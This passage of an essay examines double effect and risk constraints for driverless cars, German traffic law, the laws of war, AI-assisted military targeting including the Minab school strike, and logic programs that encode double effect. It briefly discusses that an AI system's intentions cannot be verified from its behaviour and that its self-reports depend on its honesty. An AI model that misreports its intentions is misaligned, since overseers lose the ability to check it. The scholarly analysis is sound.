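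The problem returns when the agent does not know whether his plan involves a person. Suppose the light vehicle in Block has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing only sandbags and a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a person of the same weight. The rescuer can say that he plans to use sandbags and accepts a small risk to a person as a side effect. That claim would be much less convincing if the chance of a person were 50 per cent, and ridiculous at 99 per cent. But there is no obvious point between these figures where the risk stops being a side effect and becomes part of his plan.

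Barrington proposes a model that keeps constraints absolute but allows small risks. Each option gets a duty score and an ordinary value score. In the simplest version, the agent compares expected duty scores first and looks at value only to break ties, so no amount of value can outweigh any difference in duty. That version would still keep the car in the garage. Barrington therefore rounds the expected duty score to the nearest multiple of some number *n*, which depends on the context:

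1. Choose the option with the best rounded expected duty score.
2. If several options tie, choose the one with the highest expected value, without rounding.

If each killing scores −1, a risk of killing one person rounds to zero whenever it is less than half of *n*. This is why someone is allowed to drive to the supermarket. The risk of killing a pedestrian is small enough to round to zero in the duty score, so the benefit of the trip can justify it. The possible death still counts in the value score, because killing is bad as well as forbidden.

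In the sandbag case, suppose that *n* is 0.01 and that the duty covers killing but not failing to rescue. The 0.1 per cent risk rounds to zero, so the rescuer may push to save the five. He may not push if the risk is 50 per cent, because that does not round to zero.

In the cyclist example, suppose *n* is one in 100,000. All three positions then have a rounded duty score of zero, and the car chooses by expected value. If only deaths matter, it chooses Close, as a consequentialist's car would. An absolutist who accepts Barrington's model can forbid the car from pushing an occupied vehicle, but her constraint doesn't protect cyclists from bearing a larger share of everyday risk.

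Other philosophers have suggested rounding small probabilities to zero, but Barrington's version handles large disasters better. A rule that ignores one-in-a-billion chances of killing ignores them whether one person or a billion people would die. Barrington's model counts the risk to a billion people, because the expected number of deaths is one. Barrington also considers choices where every option carries a serious risk of killing. If one option is very slightly riskier but would cure billions of headaches, a rule that always selects the smallest serious risk excludes it. With rounding, the two risks will nearly always count as equal, so curing the headaches can determine the choice.

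Any cut-off has odd effects near the boundary. With *n* at one in 100,000, the car could take a risk of 4.9 in a million if the benefit were large enough, but not one of 5.1 in a million, even to rescue a hundred people. Barrington thinks some jump of this kind is desirable, because a model that always let benefits justify extra risk would be ordinary consequentialism. This is a fair defence of having a boundary, but it doesn't help anyone choose where to put it.

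The model also breaks a rule of decision theory called the sure-thing principle. According to this principle, if you ought to do something when a certain fact is true, and ought to do it when that fact is false, you ought to do it without knowing which. Barrington imagines Ronnie pointing a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but if Ronnie doesn't pull it, many other people will die. If the bullet is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten Amber slightly, and nobody else is in danger.

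Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. If he knew the bullet was in the first chamber, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger. If he knew it was elsewhere, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But he doesn't know, and if a 1 per cent risk rounds to zero, the chance of saving many people could justify pulling the trigger. Barrington argues that breaking the principle does not make such an agent irrational. Still, Ronnie's own principles would condemn pulling the trigger whichever chamber turned out to be loaded.

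In a footnote, Barrington answers the problem of accumulating risks. An agent who has already taken some risks could round later ones more finely, and so be allowed less risk. This stops someone from splitting one certain killing into a hundred acts that each have a 1 per cent chance of killing. It works less well for a fleet. If each car keeps its own record, an old car might have to wait behind a cyclist whom a new car could overtake, and the company could reset the record by replacing its cars. If the whole fleet shares one record, all the cars may have to stop overtaking within months.

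A rule could instead limit the risk to each person. Suppose driverless cars may expose each cyclist to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. They could then pass the same cyclist 83 times a year in Close or 100 times in Middle. This protects a child who cycles to school every day better than a limit on single acts does, but it does not cap the total number of deaths. A million cyclists at the limit would still suffer 100 deaths a year, and someone would have to decide whether the benefits of the cars justified those deaths.

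Barrington's main reason for building constraints into machines is that an AI system that decides to kill millions of people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found a good reason. One can accept this argument without believing that the constraints are morally absolute. It also applies to cars. Suppose driving into a bus queue is the least harmful option once in ten million emergencies, and a fault makes the software recommend it once in 100,000. About 99 per cent of such recommendations would then be mistakes, so even a consequentialist should want the car to ignore them.

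### Rules about groups and burdens on groups

Some rules for spreading risk explicitly refer to groups of people. A car could be programmed to steer towards a man to avoid a woman, or towards an 80-year-old to avoid a 20-year-old. Other cars have no such rule but still put one group at greater risk, for instance because their cameras are worse at detecting children.

The contrast is similar to the one between intended and foreseen harm, but not quite the same. When a car turns away from the 20-year-old and kills the 80-year-old, the manoeuvre would have worked equally well if the 80-year-old had not been there, so the death is a side effect, even though the programmer deliberately made age the deciding factor. She intends to treat older people worse, but she may be sorry that any of them die. The first three conditions of double effect therefore do not clearly exclude her rule. A defender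 of double effect who wants to forbid the rule has to argue that age is not a proportionate reason or that the rule is unfair, or else add a separate constraint against discrimination.

American employment law has a closer parallel in its distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, even if the employer wishes them no harm. Disparate impact means using a practice that doesn't mention a protected characteristic but excludes many more people from one group, without sufficient justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work.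 The Supreme Court held that the requirements were illegal even without any intention to discriminate.

The Court applies a stricter standard to claims that a law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), it upheld a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans priority for government jobs, although nearly all the veterans were men. The woman who challenged the law had to show that legislators chose it "because of" its effect on women and not merely "in spite of" it. This test closely resembles the distinction between intending an effect and foreseeing it. The two cases also show that American law has not settled how much that distinction matters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

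Defenders of double effect have good reason to care about both kinds of discrimination. In a disparate-impact case, the court asks whether the employer needs the practice and whether another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm to the group. These questions resemble double effect's requirement of a proportionate reason and its duty to reduce foreseen harm. A company that knows its cars detect children badly and could fix this cheaply cannot excuse itself by saying it has nothing against children.

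Hölzer identifies three technical sources of unequal treatment. Sensors detect smaller objects less reliably, which puts children at a disadvantage. The training data may contain too few examples of some groups. The training process may also give rare cases too little weight. Engineers will not notice the result if they test only average performance and never compare performance across people of different sizes or skin tones. Engineers can correct some of these faults but can only reduce others, so Hölzer thinks policymakers must decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

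Minimising total harm can leave a small group at higher risk than everyone else. Suppose a car fails to detect adults in 10 of every 100,000 encounters and children in 20 of every 100,000. In a year with 900,000 encounters with adults and 100,000 with children, it misses 90 adults and 20 children, or 110 people. The company can afford only one of two updates. One would cut the adult rate from 10 to 4, leaving 56 misses in total. The other would cut the children's rate from 20 to 10, leaving 100. If all misses are equally harmful, a consequentialist will choose the update for adults, after which the car is five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. No child is worse off than before, but parents could reasonably ask why the company spent its money that way. Someone who gives priority to the people at greatest risk would choose the update for children, even though the car would miss 44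 more people than with the other update.

Barrington suggests an absolute ban on discriminatory policies, perhaps defined as acts whose expected value depends on which group a person belongs to. A tester could apply this definition by changing only the pedestrian's age or sex in a simulator and checking whether the car's assessment changed. The ban would forbid the rule about 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds, but it also looks too broad. A good driver leaves more room beside a small child than beside an adult because the child may run into the road, yet a car that did the same would fail the test.

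The ban might also block an accurate calculation of expected harm. If an 80-year-old is more likely than a 20-year-old to die in the same collision, a car that uses this difference to calculate harm has a reason to protect her. That discriminates against the 20-year-old, even if it seems kinder than discriminating against her. The definition also does not cover poor detection, since the car has no estimate of the age of a child it has not detected. Fixing that fault may require engineers to use groups deliberately. Hölzer notes that they have to label categories of people in the training data to improve detection of the groups being missed. Programmers could reasonably allow age in training, testing and predicting movement while forbidding it as a reason to value one life less than another.

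### The German rules

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 9, on unavoidable accidents, combines constraints with consequentialist reasoning.

| Part of rule 9 | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|
| No distinctions by personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution | Constraint |
| No offsetting of victims against one another | Constraint |
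| General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable | Consequentialist, but only a permission |
| People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved | Constraint |

These parts are hard to apply together. In Swerve, the permission to reduce injuries seems to favour turning away from the five, while the ban on offsetting victims seems to forbid it. How the last part applies depends on whether the person beside the road counts as uninvolved and on what "sacrifice" means. If sacrificing someone is using them as a means, the commission forbids pushing in Block but not turning in Swerve. If it includes causing a foreseen death, turning may be forbidden too.

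The commission suggested that software could aim to minimise the number of victims if this reduced every road user's risk equally. In the cyclist example, moving from Middle to Close lowers the total risk but raises the cyclist's, so it fails this condition unless everyone divides their travel between cycling and cars in the same proportions. Even moving from Wide to Middle fails if "equally" is read strictly, because the passenger's risk falls by five and the cyclist's by only one. The commission can hardly have wanted to rule out a change that makes both people safer.

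Germany passed its Autonomous Driving Act in 2021. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits the commission's report with preparing the way for the Act and refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of dilemmas. The main provision is now section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), a driverless car must have a system for avoiding accidents. If the car cannot avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, such as property or health, the system must weigh them and give human life the highest priority. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weight the lives by personal characteristics.

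Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in 2026 but did not change these requirements. In section 1e, the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2026), changed only the first paragraph, so that cars with European type approval or a comparable approval could qualify. The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 March 2026 without altering that part, and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, consented on 8 May. The amendment took effect on 1 July, according to *Points trading banned* (Denner, 2026).

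The duty to weigh interests is consequentialist in form, because the system compares how bad the possible results are. But the priority for life creates the same difficulty with small risks as an absolute constraint does. Taken literally, it would require a car to wreck a row of parked cars to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. Courts and engineers will presumably ignore such risks, and so will use a threshold that the legislature did not set.

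The provision's ban on weighting by personal characteristics is a constraint that covers the first part of rule 9. The provision has no counterpart to the rule's ban on offsetting victims, its permission to reduce injuries or its protection of uninvolved people. The number of people in danger is not a personal characteristic in the ordinary sense, so the provision does not settle what the car should do in Swerve. It also seems to forbid disparate treatment but not disparate impact. A car that detects children badly is not giving their lives less weight, although its makers may be failing in their general duty to avoid accidents.

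German constitutional law might supply some of the missing constraints. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane carrying innocent passengers. The Court held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects to save others. Yet by Thomson's vanishing test their deaths would be a side effect, since shooting down an empty plane would protect the people on the ground just as well. The Court's constraint is therefore broader than a ban on using people as a means. It applies to killing by the state, and it is unclear how far it limits a company that writes software for cars.

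Other requirements in section 1e apply to ordinary driving. The car has a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste explain that the car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and, if the manoeuvre would endanger people, refuse it and stop in as safe a place as possible. This limit on obeying orders also needs a threshold, because almost any manoeuvre could endanger someone. When the car stops, it must provide the greatest possible safety for its occupants, other road users and third parties, while taking due account of the traffic. The legislature did not specify what the car should do when the safest place for its occupants is more dangerous for someone else.

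According to the Library of Congress's English summary (2021), the car must obey the traffic rules by itself and must enter a minimal-risk state if it can continue only by breaking them. German drivers must leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in a town and 2 metres elsewhere. If Close leaves less room than that, the car must not use it, even though it has the lowest expected number of deaths. If Middle would take the car across a solid line, the car must not use that either and will have to wait behind the cyclist.

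## Civilian deaths in automated military targeting

The modern law of armed conflict bans attacks on civilians outright but allows, within limits, attacks on military targets that also kill civilians nearby. It therefore distinguishes roughly between deaths that an attacker intends and deaths that the attacker only foresees, a distinction that Germany's rules for driverless cars do not make. The law does this because it has to regulate people whose job includes killing. A ban on every attack that might kill a civilian would make it almost impossible to fight near a city, and armies would probably ignore it. If the law required only the best overall outcome, however, a general could bomb civilians whenever he thought this would shorten the war.

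### The rules

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 forbids armies to make civilians "the object of attack" or to use violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them. Neither ban has an exception for attacks that would bring a large military advantage, and an army may not attack civilians even in reprisal for attacks on its own civilians.

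Article 51 also prohibits attacks on military targets if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Article 57 adds a duty to take precautions. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians unless circumstances prevent it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

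By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary law still binds these states, and the ICRC explains in its online casebook that this law contains parallel rules on the conduct of hostilities.

### How closely the rules match double effect

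| Condition of double effect | Nearest rule in the Protocol | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the act | Armies may attack only military objectives (Articles 48 and 52) | A target qualifies by its contribution to the fighting, whatever the attacker's reasons |
| No intended harm, as an end or a means | Civilians may not be the object of attack (Article 51) | The rule mainly concerns where soldiers direct an attack, not why |
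| Proportionate reason | Civilian harm may not be excessive (Articles 51 and 57) | Only military advantage counts, not the justice of the war |
| Reducing the harm | Precautions in attack (Article 57) | The legal duty is compulsory and detailed, while many versions of double effect omit it |

Courts can often decide what the object of an attack was without knowing what the attackers wanted. If a missile destroys a block of flats with nothing military in or near it, the attackers will struggle to argue that the deaths were incidental. McMahan's two pilots, who bomb the same facility beside the same hospital, are a harder case because both aim at a military objective. The ban on spreading terror would probably cover the pilot who wants the children in the hospital dead, but only if terror is his primary purpose. The ban might not cover a pilot who mainly wants to destroy the facility but also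 chose it because the children's deaths would frighten their government. His attack would still be wrong under double effect, because he intends those deaths as a means.

The Protocol also depends on a narrower idea of intention than lawyers often use. Gould, in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, notes that law in English-speaking countries generally treats the results a person foresees as intended. Under that test, an officer who bombed an arms factory, knowing that people next door would die, would be attacking those people, and the proportionality rule would have no foreseen deaths to regulate.

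The laws of war match double effect least closely on proportionate reason. The same laws apply to both sides, so even an army that invades without a just cause may count the destruction of a defender's tank as a military advantage. Aquinas thought that a war needed a just cause, so someone who follows him would not see that army's success as a good effect and could not accept any civilian death as proportionate to it.

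The legal rules do not show that double effect is true, because a rule consequentialist could defend the same treaty. She could argue that commanders would overestimate how much terror helps them win, and that each side spares civilians partly because it hopes the other will. She could support an absolute ban on attacking civilians and still believe that, in principle, a sufficiently useful attack on them would be right.

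### Costs to soldiers and duties to victims

Michael Walzer thought that soldiers could satisfy the traditional conditions too easily, because in battle they usually concentrate on the enemy and so do not intend civilian deaths. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he amended the principle so that soldiers must also try to reduce the deaths they foresee, and must accept more risk to themselves in doing so. One of his examples is the Free French pilots who bombed targets in occupied France during the Second World War and flew low to aim more accurately, although this put them in greater danger. Walzer would not require soldiers to take risks that would almost certainly make the operation fail.

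Article 57 requires feasible precautions but does not specify how much danger soldiers must accept. A commander could therefore say that flying low was not feasible because he would lose too many pilots. Under Walzer's amendment, the danger to the pilots would not by itself excuse him.

A consequentialist who valued every life equally would want the pilots to fly low only if fewer people would die overall, counting any who died later because the army had fewer pilots. Walzer could ask the pilots to take more risk than that, since they are the ones putting the civilians in danger.

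Gould thinks the ordinary doctrine is too permissive, although he accepts that the difference between intending and foreseeing matters morally. He uses an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who imagines running a marathon knowing it will wear down his shoes. Bratman does not intend to wear them down, because he makes no plans to, but he still wears them down intentionally. In the same way, a planner who bombs a factory can kill the people next door intentionally even though their deaths are not part of his plan. Gould holds the planner responsible for those deaths even if the attack was permissible, and concludes that "even permissible injuries call for reparation".

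Gould acknowledges that strict Thomists also hold agents responsible for the harm they foresee, but he objects that the doctrine tests only whether an act is permissible and leaves the question of responsibility open. A defender could reply, as Moschella does to other critics, that double effect is only one part of an account of acting well. That seems fair, but a military planner is likely to use the test without the rest of the account. Articles 51 and 57 have the same gap, because neither requires an army to compensate the families of civilians killed in a lawful attack, or even to find out how many died.

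### Turning a judgement into a number

Armed forces now use software to sort intelligence and propose targets. The Pentagon's main system is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude helps rank the targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

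Accounts differ on how quickly the system generated targets. Military Times reports that it produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, but the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* cites US Central Command's claim that it was generating 1,000 targets an hour.

Preset limits on expected civilian deaths are older than automated targeting. Military lawyers call such a limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A government or senior commander decides how many civilian deaths planners may expect from an attack before they must seek higher approval or abandon it. Software that estimates deaths for every target would make such a limit easy to apply.

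Suppose the limit is five civilian deaths. Planners expect one attack to destroy a parked supply lorry and kill four civilians. They expect another to destroy a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a crowded town and kill six. Only the first attack is under the limit, yet four deaths seem excessive for destroying a lorry, while six may not be excessive for saving a town. The limit is based on expected civilian harm and doesn't take military advantage into account.

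If a commander sets a different limit on civilian deaths for each type of target, such as zero for a lorry and 20 for a rocket launcher, he decides in advance that destroying any launcher, even one that has run out of rockets, can justify 20 civilian deaths.

A planner who sees only the expected number of civilian deaths also cannot tell whether there was doubt about what the target is. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a building is a school with 150 people inside, and a 98 per cent chance that it holds no civilians, an attack that would kill everyone inside has an expected toll of three, which is under the limit. But under Article 52, planners who doubt whether a school or house has a military use must presume that it does not. The article does not specify how much doubt is enough, so 2 per cent might not count.

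A limit on the civilian deaths expected from each attack does not limit the total, because the number of attacks can rise. Suppose an army makes ten attacks a day, each expected to kill four civilians, for a total of 40 expected deaths. New software lets it make 50 attacks a day, each expected to kill two. Each attack is now less dangerous to civilians, but the expected daily total has risen to 100. A consequentialist would accept the change only if the extra attacks did enough good, for instance by ending the war sooner.

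### The case for the limit

A consequentialist can still prefer a numerical limit on expected civilian deaths to unaided judgement. Two officers with the same facts may disagree about what is excessive, and an officer whose friends died that morning may be more willing to accept civilian deaths. The same limit would apply to all of them. Using a limit also leaves a record of the estimates, so investigators can compare them with the actual deaths and correct the method.

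A low limit might also save lives. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired American general David Deptula recalls the 2015 campaign against ISIS in Syria. Planners told him that approving a target could take more than 45 days, because they could not attack some targets unless they were certain of causing no civilian harm. Palantir now offers a tool that makes operators check selected sources for schools, hospitals and homes near a target. If such checks were reliable, an army could keep a low limit without such long delays.

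The claim that the limit makes decisions easier to audit is weak unless someone counts the actual deaths. Marc Garlasco, who has investigated airstrikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that ground investigations in Afghanistan stopped in 2015, so nobody compared expected deaths with actual ones. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson said in March 2026 that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes. Investigators cannot evaluate software if they don't know which attacks involved it.

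There is also little sign so far that the software saves lives. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven may not have caused the rise in deaths, because some campaigns are larger or closer to cities than others. But the consequentialist defence depends on results, so its supporters need to show that the software reduces harm.

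### The objection from practical wisdom

A follower of Aristotle would object to a limit on civilian deaths even if every estimate were accurate. To judge whether civilian harm is excessive, a commander has to compare lives with military advantage. The two have no common unit, and choosing a maximum number of deaths does not provide a way to relate them. Noll (2013), in *Analogy at War*, relates the legal rule of proportionality to analogical thinking in the Thomistic tradition, and argues that it presupposes a third element to which both losses and advantage can be related.

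In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC described proportionality as above all a matter of common sense and good faith. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. The Salmanticenses similarly appealed to the judgement of a prudent man.

An officer develops practical wisdom by making difficult decisions and learning from the results, and he will get little practice if he only compares an estimate of civilian deaths with a limit. If software also drafts the legal justification, he may read the reasons for an attack only after the software has recommended it. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch research institute HCSS, warns that the speed and scale of such systems could make relying on numbers riskier and strengthen an illusion of precision.

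A consequentialist can reply that common sense and good faith are hard to check, and that commanders have often shown too little of either. The two sides could still agree to use the limit to add to human judgement, by pausing any attack with a high estimate of civilian deaths until a senior officer has thought about it. Treating a low estimate as permission would replace that judgement, and may also lead planners to break Article 57, which requires them to reduce civilian deaths even when the expected number is small.

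### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people were killed, more than 100 of them under 12. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites Iranian state media reporting that at least 168 children were killed. A Bloomberg report, summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, puts the number of children killed at 123.

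Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school. President Trump blamed Iran without offering evidence, Allam reports in *The US built a blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties*.

The site had once been part of a military compound, but walls had separated the two for years. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

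The role of AI is in dispute. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed those who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Albergotti argued that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the attack.

Bloomberg's sources later said that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express notes that the Pentagon has not released the full investigation and that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The accounts are partly compatible, because some people may have left an error in the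 records while others trusted the software to find it.

If the reports are right, the distinction between intended and foreseen harm has little bearing on the case. The people who approved the attack apparently believed the building was military, so they neither intended nor foresaw the children's deaths. A preset limit would probably not have helped either, because an estimate based on the same database would have included few or no children. The important duty was to verify the target. The legal presumption that a school is civilian could protect this one only if somebody realised it might be a school.

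A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding is not binding. Under the Protocol, indiscriminate attacks are distinct from attacks directed at civilians, so this accusation does not require proof that anyone aimed at the children.

Walzer's amendment is useful here, although the people who launched the missiles may have faced little danger. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets, and American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. More checking would have taken time and might have lost them the element of surprise, which could have put American forces in greater danger later. On Walzer's view, they should have been willing to accept some of that danger.

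The military had also reduced the staff who might have helped. Allam reports that it had assigned around 200 people to a programme for reducing civilian harm, but ended the programme's mission under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

Hegseth told senators that humans, not AI, make lethal decisions. Lyngaas explains that the law holds commanders responsible but does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process they may use AI. Cusimano Love writes in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) that Pope Leo's encyclical also requires human control and that responsibility be traceable to human decisions. But human approval provides little control if people don't have time to examine what they approve. The Norwegian Refugee Council warns in *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026) that AI systems can generate targets faster than people can accurately validate them.

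Gould's argument about reparation concerns deaths that planners foresee, so it does not directly cover this case. But if an army owes something to the families of people it kills in a permissible attack, it should owe at least as much to families whose children died because its records were out of date.

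## Programming the two kinds of reasoning

To apply a limit on civilian deaths, software has to produce only one number. A program that applied consequentialism in full would need far more information, and one that applied double effect in full would need even more.

To minimise expected harm, a program needs a list of the available manoeuvres, the possible outcomes of each, the probabilities of those outcomes and a scale for how bad each outcome is. A program that applies double effect needs all of this too, because judging whether there is a proportionate reason for a harm requires some estimate of the good and bad effects. It also needs a classification of acts as permitted or forbidden, a model of what causes what, and a record of what the system is trying to achieve.

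Measuring harm can cause problems even without comparing injuries to deaths. Under one popular definition, a choice harms someone who would have been better off under a different choice. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, use three tuberculosis treatments to show that this definition can rank options in a circle. Treatment B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A.

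The same thing can happen to a car. Suppose three situations are equally likely, and the table gives the severity of a pedestrian's injury in each.

| Manoeuvre | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Brake | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Steer right | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the car compares two manoeuvres at a time by how often each would leave the pedestrian worse off than the other, steering left beats braking, braking beats steering right, and steering right beats steering left. Expected harm avoids this cycle because it gives each manoeuvre its own score, and here all three tie. For this reason, Sawant and Stensrud recommend a definition based on expected utility.

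### Double effect as a proof

The most ambitious early attempt to program double effect came from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and is described in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). Two other groups had already written programs for double effect, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought those programs used logics too weak to represent beliefs and intentions. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, credit Bringsjord and his collaborators as the first they know of to put principles like double effect into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

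A logic of intentions must handle cases like McMahan's pilot, who intends to bomb a city but not his cousins. Beliefs and knowledge cause the same difficulty. Suppose an investigator knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife, but does not know that Moe owns it. If a programmer treats "knows" as an ordinary relation, the program can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and wrongly conclude that the investigator knows Moe is the killer. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a logic that blocks this substitution with special operators for knowing, believing, desiring, intending and being obliged. The logic also tracks which facts start and stop being true as events happen.

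Their program approves an action if it meets these conditions:

- The action is not of a forbidden type, according to a ranking of actions that the programmer supplies.
- The good effects minus the bad effects, up to a chosen time limit, come to more than a chosen threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect, and that effect is good enough to pass the threshold without help from the others.
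- The program cannot prove that the agent intends any bad effect.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They also describe a condition that requires the agent to prefer not being in the situation, but they left it out of the program because it involves difficult reasoning about what the agent would do if things were different.

To test whether a bad effect is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in that effect. If the good effect then does not occur, the bad effect was a means to it. This test resembles Thomson's vanishing test and avoids part of the problem of closeness. In Block, the lorry reaches the five without the occupant, so the program counts her death as a means even if the rescue requires only her weight.

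Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried the program on two cases from a set of 19 trolley problems that other researchers had given to human subjects. In both, a trolley is heading for two people. The agent can save them in one case by switching the trolley to a track with one person on it, and in the other by pushing one person in front of it. Each death counts as −1 and the threshold is 0.5, so saving two people while killing one gives a large enough net benefit. The program approved the switch and rejected the push, which failed only the deletion test.

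Surprisingly, the push passed the conditions about intention. The programmers had told the agent that it ought to save the two people, and the logic turns an obligation the agent recognises into an intention. Neither simulation turns the steps of a plan into intentions, so the agent intends to save the two but never intends to kill the person it pushes. This is the narrow reading of Aquinas that Mangan rejected, on which people intend only their ultimate goals.

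The omission matters for triple effect, Kamm's idea that an agent can act because a harm will occur without acting in order to produce it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat triple effect as a weaker rule, which allows harm as a means as long as the agent does not explicitly intend it. They say their own conditions include this rule and add to it. But if a programmer removed the deletion test to get triple effect by itself, the push would pass all the remaining conditions, even though Kamm would not allow it. A program would have to record why the agent takes each step in order to separate her loop case from the footbridge case.

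The program was also slow. Working out what would happen with and without the switch took about 1.7 seconds, and the deletion test took another half second. A car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour covers 44 metres in that time. Designers could run the checks on typical cases before a car goes on sale, but the program cannot handle uncertainty, which is present in nearly every real case.

### Checking an existing system

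Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that engineers could build a new system around their conditions, or use them in a layer that checks an existing system of any design. The layer would need information about the system's intentions and what it treats as forbidden.

Observing a system's behaviour would not be enough to verify its intentions. In their example, two cars must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Double effect forbids its action but permits the other car's, though the movements are identical. Knowing what the system values would not be enough either, since someone can value a million dollars highly without intending to win it, because the chance is so small. They think verification is impossible if the system is a black box. Engineers could make it report its intentions, but would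 then be relying on its honesty.

*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applied the same conditions to guns that lock themselves. In one simulation, the software took less than a second to prove that it must lock an attacker's gun. In the other, it took three seconds to prove that it must not lock a gun that would be used to kill the attacker and save four police officers. The software needs accurate information about what the person holding the gun intends, which is hard to determine.

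This work has continued in other parts of ethics. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), for example, translates Kant's test of whether a principle could become a universal law into a modal logic for machines.

### Double effect as a causal model

Martin Mose Bentzen, of the Technical University of Denmark, had proposed a simpler method in 2016. He describes a situation as a model containing actions, causes, intentions and utilities, and double effect permits an action if a certain formula is true in the model. Checking the formula against a small, finite model always produces an answer, whereas a search for a proof in the logic used by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord might never end. They pointed out, though, that Bentzen had not written a program.

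*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) introduced a software library that applies several principles to the same causal model. The principles include utilitarianism, double effect and a rule inspired by Pareto's idea of improving things for some people without making them worse for others. Since the principles all use the same facts, a difference in facts cannot explain why two of them give different verdicts.

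According to the slides for the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Part II*, HERA also has a principle called "do no instrumental harm", which they class as consequentialist. That seems odd if the principle forbids a death as a means but allows the same death as a side effect, because the outcome is the same.

Lindner also co-wrote *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), which applies the method to plans with several steps. The software can identify the fact that makes a plan impermissible, such as the badness of a lie it contains. A regulator could use this to find out whether a car's software ruled out a push because of the risk of a pile-up or because someone was in the other vehicle.

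Even so, few programmers have tried double effect. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviewed 60 papers and listed three applied frameworks that used double effect and seven that used utilitarianism.

### The two procedures on Swerve and Block

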